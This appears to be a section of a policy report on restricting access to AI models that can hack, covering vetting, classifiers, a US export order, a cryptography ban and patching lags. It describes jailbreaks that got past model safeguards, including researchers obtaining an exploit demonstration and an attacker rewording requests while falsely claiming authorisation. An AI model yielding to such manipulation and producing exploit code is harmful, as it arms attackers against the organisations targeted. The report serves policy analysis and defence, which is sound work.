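When a developer withholds a model, criminals have no public account to buy or steal. The limited evidence suggests that this is effective against them. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. Each new partner adds some risk, since the known leaks of Meta's and Mistral's weights came from copies shared with outsiders. But Glasswing members appear to use Mythos as a service, so a careless member could expose a login but not the weights.

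However, the next-best models remain on sale. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* describes tests by XBOW, a company that automates security testing. GPT-5.5 missed 10% of the flaws, while GPT-5 missed 40%. GPT-5.5 also did better without a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it. XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, said cheaper models can now outperform a frontier model on some tasks because users can afford to run them for longer. XBOW also rates GLM-5.2 highly, and anyone can download that model.

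### Vetted customers and identity checks

Vetted access lets more people in. A security professional applies, and the developer checks their identity and their reason for needing the model before relaxing some of its safeguards. Anthropic does this through its Cyber Verification Program. OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

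There is little public evidence of how often vetting admits the wrong people. Vetting should work better than an ordinary sign-up check because applicants must show that they have an employer or a record of security work, and the developer can watch a small group closely.

Identity checks on ordinary customers are weaker. They link an account to a phone number, a payment card or an official document, which deters casual offenders and gives police a lead. But criminals buy accounts and stolen keys on illicit markets, so the name on an account is often somebody else's. In the OALABS case, the attacker was using a web developer's copy of Claude, so even a perfect identity check would have identified the developer.

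Developers don't always know basic facts about their customers. In June 2026 Anthropic admitted that it could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers may now need controls for checking nationality.

### Classifiers, monitoring and bans

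A classifier is a small AI system that checks a user's requests and the model's answers, and intervenes when they look dangerous. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a risky request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch.

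Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Because of this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. The greater danger is a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before launch, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

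Monitoring can catch some of what the classifiers miss. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that staff can study jailbreaks and shut down attacks. But a ban may come too late for the first victims. The extortionist whose accounts Anthropic banned in 2025 may already have attacked 17 organisations.

Rescorla calls safeguards on hosted models "modestly effective" and thinks it is impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, who can turn to open models. Only one of Anthropic's misuse cases from 2026 involved Fable or Mythos, which is a little more encouraging, though safeguards may not be the only reason the number is so low.

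### The June 2026 export order

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed a much blunter control. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could have applied for a licence to let foreigners use the models.

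Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale.

Amazon researchers had prompted the order by finding a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the government didn't publish the order, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions reports, based on anonymous sources, that officials feared a group linked to China might use such a bypass to reach Mythos's abilities.

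Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new. Anthropic later tested older models on the same flaws. All of them could write the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, which the order could not restrict. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can easily check the claim.

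Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order's use of export law unprecedented. Commerce relied partly on a power to control emerging technologies and partly on a rule meant to keep goods from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown notes that this rule is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, whereas the order applied to foreigners from anywhere. Commerce had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely doesn't count as exporting it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

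On 26 June the government let a set of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day after nearly three weeks offline. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help write standards for future models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

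Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks, more than 99% of the time, the technique Amazon had found. That figure applies only to this technique, and the classifier interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

The order was poorly suited to the threat from criminals because it restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to apply it as written, an American criminal could have kept using Fable, while a British hospital's security team would have lost access.

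### The dispute over cryptography

The second intervention concerned what people may ask a model to do. Cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank payments and private messages, depends on problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one attack seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use.

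VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that by then Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all of them did.

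On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

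The two companies had limited access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and decided not to publish their methods, but they announced no pause. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

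On 8 December Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to develop new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography. The ban includes attempts to solve the mathematical problems that this cryptography depends on (CBS News, *Anthropic bars Claude from being used to crack encryption*). Classifiers enforce the ban on Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, even for members of the Cyber Verification Program (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude from developing new ways to break encryption*). Customers may still add encryption to an app or look for bugs in encryption code. Anthropic expects the checks to affect fewer than six per 100,000 Opus sessions.

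The same day, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). VandeHei attributes the request to the administration as a whole, so the two accounts may not directly contradict each other. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the government helps developers decide which models are released in the United States.

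Banning requests to attack encryption works better here than banning certain kinds of users, because few customers need to make such requests and a criminal who was refused would have trouble finding another model good enough. A foreign intelligence agency was never likely to send secret codebreaking work to an American company's servers, so to keep the discoveries from such an agency, the companies have to protect the findings and the models that produced them.

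### Checks on customers of rented computing

Someone who already has a model's weights still needs chips to run it. A cloud company can ask customers who they are and what they plan to do, and question unusually large orders. The US rule of November 2026 requires some of these checks from overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce's power to control remote computing more generally is less certain. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to grant that power, which suggests lawmakers thought Commerce lacked it.

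These checks work much better for detecting training than use. A customer training a frontier model stands out, but a gang renting about 24 chips to run Kimi K3.1 Pro resembles many lawful start-ups. To find the gang, a cloud company would have to examine what each small customer was doing, which would greatly reduce those customers' privacy.

### Which actors each control affects

In the table below, a control "stops" an actor if it would probably keep that actor from the model or computing power it protects. It "slows" an actor if it adds cost, delay or risk. "Leading state" means a hostile state with China's resources.

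| Control | Lone offender | Organised criminal group | State-linked group | Leading state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen partners only | Stops: no account to buy | Stops: would need a break-in, and the known attempt failed | Slows: a state may help with a break-in | Slows: can try to steal the model or build its own |
| Vetted access | Stops: few have a record to show | Slows: vetting will miss some false applicants | Slows: may have lawful companies behind it | Slows: has its own models, though weaker ones |
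| Identity checks | Slows: needs someone else's account | Slows: has to pay for accounts | Slows: has to pay for accounts | Does not affect: can issue real documents |
| Classifiers, monitoring and bans | Slows: a ban may follow the first attacks | Slows: has to replace lost accounts | Slows: records may expose its sponsor | Slows: records may expose its operation |
| Checks on rented computing | Does not affect: can rarely afford the chips | Slows: has to find a careless host | Slows: may borrow its state's chips | Slows: China rents some computing abroad |
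| Ban on breaking cryptography | Stops: has no other model good enough | Stops: has no other model good enough | Slows: may get help from state codebreakers | Does not affect: would keep such work at home |
| Weight security | Stops: lacks the skill, unless an insider | Stops: if the laboratory is at RAND's level 3 | Slows: a state may lend it tools | Slows: can keep trying for years |
| Chip export controls | Does not affect: needs few chips | Does not affect: can rent what it needs | Does not affect: uses models others trained | Slows: limits training without preventing it |

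Much of the table rests on reasoning about resources, because the public record contains few attempts against most of these controls. It is still fairly clear that no single control stops a leading state, but several would probably keep criminals from the strongest closed models. The cost of training helps, because a gang that can't train its own frontier model has to get past the controls of one of the few owners.

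But if a gang is content with K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges, the only control in the table that applies to it is the one on rented computing. Martin reports that Britain's NCSC thinks open models are likely to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027, so the controls marked "stops" keep actors from any particular ability only temporarily.

### What legitimate users lose

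Glasswing helped large technology companies first. IAPS found that it appeared to leave out Siemens, Rockwell, Schneider Electric and other major makers of the equipment that controls power grids and factories. Organisations that run this equipment are slow to install fixes. In one survey, only 15% did so at least once a month. Even with access, volunteers who maintain open-source software may have been little better off, because Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to run as Opus 4.6, and few people will spend thousands of dollars looking for flaws when the reward is little or nothing.

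Classifiers have a different drawback, because they also restrict legitimate security work. Anthropic said at launch that Fable switched to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. For people who work in security, "that 5% is the job", according to CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5*. CovertSwarm is itself an affected customer, since it sells simulated attacks to companies that want to test their defences. Its staff ask a model for much the same things as a criminal would, and a classifier cannot reliably tell them apart based only on the request. This is the best argument for vetting, which adds information about the person asking.

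The cryptography ban has no such exception. Anthropic warned that it might also block people who design new encryption or work on related mathematics, such as number theory. Claude might now refuse to help an outside researcher test a scheme like HAWK. The July attack showed why such tests are useful, because it exposed a weakness before anyone depended on the scheme. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that month that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", because the world was still choosing its new standards (quoted in Willison, 2026). The laboratories later found weaknesses in cryptography already in use, which makes openness harder to justify.

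US allies lost the most from the June order. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the order made no exception for British officials or anyone else from an allied country. Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos to Glasswing's international partners when the US government lifted the controls. A government that can suddenly lose a security tool has a reason to prefer an open model, even a Chinese one, because nobody can switch it off.

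### Safeguards for open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can control access only before it publishes the model. Policy proposals therefore focus on what the developer puts into the model, what it learns about the model's abilities and when it releases the weights.

Filtering the training data is the most durable of these measures, but it suits biology better than hacking. Evo 2's developers could leave out dangerous viruses and still have a useful model. Leaving out everything a hacker might need would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming, since finding a flaw takes the same understanding of code as fixing one. Filtering also works best when the missing material is hard for users to find or understand.

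Testing before release would at least show the developer and the government what abilities they are about to give away. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, proposes controls on specific dangerous abilities, such as reliably writing exploits for serious flaws, instead of on whole models. A test for this purpose has to measure whether a model can carry out an attack. The open model DeepSeek-R1 scored over 90% on a set of multiple-choice questions about hacking, but that shows only knowledge. AISI's cyber ranges are a better guide, but AISI published its results for K3.1 Pro about a month after the weights were due, too late to affect the release.

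A developer can also delay release, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. While only vetted partners have the model, they can use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems, and the developer can still decide against release if tests go badly. De Gregorio suggests going further by publishing most of a model and keeping its most sensitive parts under licence, but accepts that this would be technically difficult.

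A law could require any of these steps. The EU's AI Act applies to any model that a developer makes available in the EU, including through a download site, and sets extra duties for the most capable ones. De Gregorio explains that the Act's exemption for open-source models is awkward. A strict reading would deny the exemption to most open-weight models, because their developers keep the training data private, and might discourage developers from releasing them. A loose reading could let dangerous models avoid scrutiny.

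Once the weights are public, no law can control who uses them. The developer can't monitor or block users, and investigators may be unable to tell which model an attacker used. A government can fine the developer but can't recall the copies people have saved. A ban on modifying the model would be just as hard to enforce, since the people most likely to make harmful changes are already breaking the law.

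## Whether restricting access buys useful time

Most access controls keep an ability from criminals only until some company publishes a model that has it. Their value therefore depends on how long that takes and on what defenders do in the meantime.

### Nonproliferation and adaptation

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare AI chips to uranium. They want to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and adding safeguards to models.

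The policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that the danger is real but thinks the comparison with weapons materials fails, because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly even as the best model costs more to train each year. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear controls were enormously costly even with a physical bottleneck to enforce.

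Toner proposes treating the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to help the operators of essential services improve their security, get the newest AI into defensive software and plan for recovery after a major attack. Toner supports short delays to open release because they lengthen the buffer, but warns that it may still be too short if AI advances very fast. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already argued that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones.

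Uren has less faith in safeguards than Toner does and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors unwinnable. The novice who broke into 14 companies ran more than 1,000 sessions, and GPT-5.2 flagged only one breach of its rules while Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, the attacker reworded the request and claimed to be authorised. Uren concludes that nobody can tell a criminal from a security tester without knowing more about the person asking.

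In June 2026, the Five Eyes agencies told organisations to act at once. They expected models capable of serious cyber harm to be publicly available within months. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*). Uren takes this as an admission that restriction has failed. The agencies didn't go that far in the quoted statement, since organisations would need to prepare even if governments were also trying to slow the spread of these models.

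The two main camps disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only a delay of a year or two. The two camps still disagree about how long a delay is achievable, whether defenders would use it, and whether some abilities are too dangerous to spread at all.

### How long the delay lasts

Restricting access keeps new hacking abilities from criminals only for a short time. In July 2026, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges after about four and a half months. Keeping an ability from criminals for years would require every capable developer in China, the United States and Europe to stop publishing weights.

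A few months' notice can still be useful. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest range in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168. Britain's NCSC cautioned that nobody was defending the range, so the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But it expects open models to have comparable ability during 2027, and on 1 December it advised organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours and to replace or disconnect any that they can't patch, scan or monitor. The agency used a closed model's results to tell defenders what criminals may soon be able to do, which is close to what Toner proposed.

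### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Software flaws are being discovered much faster. By 9 November, 93,450 had been published that year, according to the security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month. But Microsoft's Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small share of flaws.

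Fixing has not kept up everywhere. The best public evidence covers the open-source software that Anthropic scans with Mythos Preview and its other models. Anthropic (2026) gave these figures for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security companies | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those reviewers | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 5,087 |
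| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Critics quote a lower number of fixes. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the figure of 629 is higher because it includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on flaws, and that neither number includes what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

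Even by Anthropic's count, the backlog is growing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and maintainers had fixed 97, according to figures relayed in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Over the next five and a half months, Anthropic reported about 3,500 more and maintainers fixed 532. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports still open in November.

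The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without outside review, and some will be mistaken. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, had checked 34 of 45 reports by early November and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. Many reports were also only weeks old when Anthropic published its count.

Anthropic said in May that the bottleneck was a shortage of people to check, report and fix flaws and to get the fixes installed. It had the same problem in October. It had found over 29,000 possible flaws and reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). It has since sent thousands of unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moves some of the checking to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

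A flaw that waits in a queue may not stay secret. VulnCheck reports that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. If other people found some of these independently, attackers could find them too. So far attackers have made little use of such flaws. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of attacks on only two.

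### Whether attacks have risen

Until the autumn, attackers seemed to be changing more slowly than researchers. The security company Rapid7 found AI playing an active part in only 8% of the threat reports it tracked between July and September (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). One of its executives said a surge in AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized". In early November, Martin wrote that experts had yet to see exploitation rise in line with discovery.

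On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers combined freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. They exploited only familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The attacks are also conspicuous, so a company that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing them.

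This supports Uren's view of everyday hacking, because restricting the newest closed models would have stopped few of these attacks. It is weaker evidence about attacks on harder targets, which may require abilities that open models don't yet have.

### The PHP emergency

Events in October 2026 show how a discovery by defenders can turn into a race. PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several worrying bugs in it in 2024. Nobody could exploit them at the time, so they went unfixed. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that PHP's small team of maintainers had known about the problem.

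In 2026 researchers at the security company Calif, with some help from AI, turned two flaws into a working attack called PHP2Shell, which let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in. Calif reported the flaws privately to the PHP Foundation, which gave the maintainers months to prepare a fix.

Word of the flaws got out before the maintainers released the fix. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempts to use them to 17 October, four days before the fix. The maintainers published emergency updates on 21 October, and mass attempts began soon afterwards. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by the next day, though German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Banks in Japan went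 offline.

*PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls and got into a network connected to the US government. But the wave of mass break-ins many people expected had not come by the end of the month.

Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known break-ins doesn't answer the question, because fast patching and a false alarm would both have led to few break-ins. Defenders were also lucky that the flaws proved hard to exploit.

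Private disclosure gave the people writing the fix months to work, but website owners had only a few hours or days to install it. Many of them acted because the story was on the news. Those running old software had fewer options. The flaws affected every version back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, but OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists no fix for versions before 7.4.

### How fast organisations patch

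*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days to patch others. The credit-rating agency Moody's calculated these figures from data collected in February 2026, so patching may have sped up since.

A rough calculation shows how these times compare with the lag. Suppose that a closed model finds a flaw on the day of its release, that the maintainer takes *F* days to issue a fix, and that half of the remaining unpatched systems get the fix every 107 days. If open models can find the same flaw after *L* days, then the share of systems still exposed at that point is:

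share exposed = 2^(−(L − F)/107)

| Time to issue a fix | Exposed after a 4-month lag | Exposed after a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 25% |
| 90 days | 81% | 45% |

Ninety days is a common deadline for maintainers, so the second row is more realistic. The table assumes systems get patched at a steady rate, but some owners never patch, which would leave more systems exposed than the table shows.

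Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw. This is much easier than finding it from scratch, so they may not need a frontier model. Pogorelec reports that attackers took an average of three days to start exploiting serious flaws after disclosure. For an organisation that takes months to patch, a flaw that a defender's AI finds early may therefore become dangerous sooner than if nobody had found it.

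*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) reports a much longer delay, a median of 272 days between a flaw's publication and its confirmed use in an attack, across 1,656 flaws in a US government catalogue. Rapid7 looked only at newly exploited flaws, while the catalogue includes many old ones that officials added long after publication. Both datasets suggest that those who patch slowly are at risk from flaws that already have a fix.

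Comparable figures for hospitals are scarce, but WannaCry disrupted hospitals in Britain's National Health Service about two months after Microsoft issued a fix. Hospitals often have to wait for a manufacturer's approval before they can update medical equipment. Factories and power plants may have to wait for a planned shutdown, and the survey IAPS cites found that few install fixes every month. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

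### Who the delay protects

| Group | What it can do within four to seven months | Protection from the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Large software companies with early access | Find and fix flaws in their own products | High |
| People whose phones and browsers update automatically | Receive those fixes within days | High |
| Firms that patch within days | Install almost every fix that arrives in time | High |
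| Typical firms | Install perhaps half of the fixes | Partial |
| Hospitals | Update office computers, but often not medical equipment | Low to partial |
| Operators of industrial equipment | Isolate the most exposed machines | Low, unless they disconnect them |
| Users of abandoned software | Replace it or take it offline | None, because no fix will come |

The delay therefore helps those who were already best protected the most. Some of the others could use the time for defences that don't depend on a patch. For example, a hospital that can't update a scanner can disconnect it from the internet, make backups, and practise working without its computers.

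### The case for even a short delay

A short delay prevents some damage even if defenders don't use it to patch anything. Suppose a new ability would let criminals do $1 billion of damage a year. Keeping it from them for five months would prevent about $400 million of that damage. Each new generation of models brings another delay, so criminals would always be some months behind.

Defenders have also made some use of the time. Outsiders can't check how many critical flaws Glasswing members have fixed in their own systems, but a single fix in a popular browser or operating system can protect hundreds of millions of people.

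Opponents can reply that this counts only the attacks that need the new ability. The attackers in the NCSC's November warning used cheap models against old weaknesses, so delaying the release of better models wouldn't have affected them. A delay also only postpones the damage if defenders leave the same systems unpatched. These points reduce the value of a delay but don't eliminate it, because some attacks, including those on AISI's hardest range, were beyond any open model in 2026.

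### The case that restriction mostly burdens defenders

Critics argue that restricting access hinders defenders more than criminals, who can use open models or stolen accounts while a small company's security staff have to apply for access and put up with refusals. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that overemphasizing nonproliferation weakens American security, and that hardening the systems in use matters more as models spread.

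Even if attackers and defenders had the same model, attackers would get more out of it, according to the reasoning of Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, which Martin (2026) sets out in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's AI gets immediate feedback on whether a break-in worked, and the attacker usually loses nothing if it fails. A defender's AI gets no such clear feedback, and it works on live systems, where a bad patch can shut down the company it was meant to protect. A person therefore has to approve each important step.

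Chismon's argument can also support restriction, because if equal access favours attackers, defenders need a head start. The evidence on fixing bugs also suggests that a lack of powerful models doesn't hold most defenders back. Anthropic widened access in October, but Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI* that experts still considered fixing bugs the real bottleneck. Curl's maintainer needed fewer mistaken reports, and a hospital needs staff who can install updates.

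So restriction probably harms most defenders less than its critics say, but it achieves less than its supporters hope while fixing flaws remains so slow. Spending more on fixes would make the same delay more valuable. Glasswing members can use Anthropic's credits to write fixes as well as to find flaws, but the credits don't pay volunteers to review those fixes. In June OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits announced Patch the Planet, a programme to help improve open-source software.

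### Abilities that may be too dangerous to spread

Longer restriction is easier to justify where defenders have no quick fix. Companies can patch a web server in an afternoon, but replacing the cryptography in banks, phones and government systems takes years. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had this reason to withhold their methods for attacking encryption. The restriction need not be permanent, because the methods will lose most of their value once everyone has moved to the new standards, although messages already intercepted and stored will remain at risk.

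Biological weapons are harder to adapt to. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved unusually fast, but that still took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome. Bengio and colleagues put open models less than a year behind closed ones on general tests, so an ability could spread before anyone had developed a vaccine against the threat it created. Toner still prefers adaptation, and suggests that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA and that governments stockpile protective equipment and invest in broad-spectrum drugs. Toner thinks the buffer for models that can help novices make known pathogens had already begun in 2025.

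Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a stronger argument for restricting access when the threat is biological weapons than when it is hacking. Developers can leave dangerous biological data out of a model's training with little effect on most users, and an attacker still needs a laboratory and materials, which governments can monitor. Even a partial restriction could be worth keeping for many years, because a single successful attack might kill far more people than any cyber attack so far.
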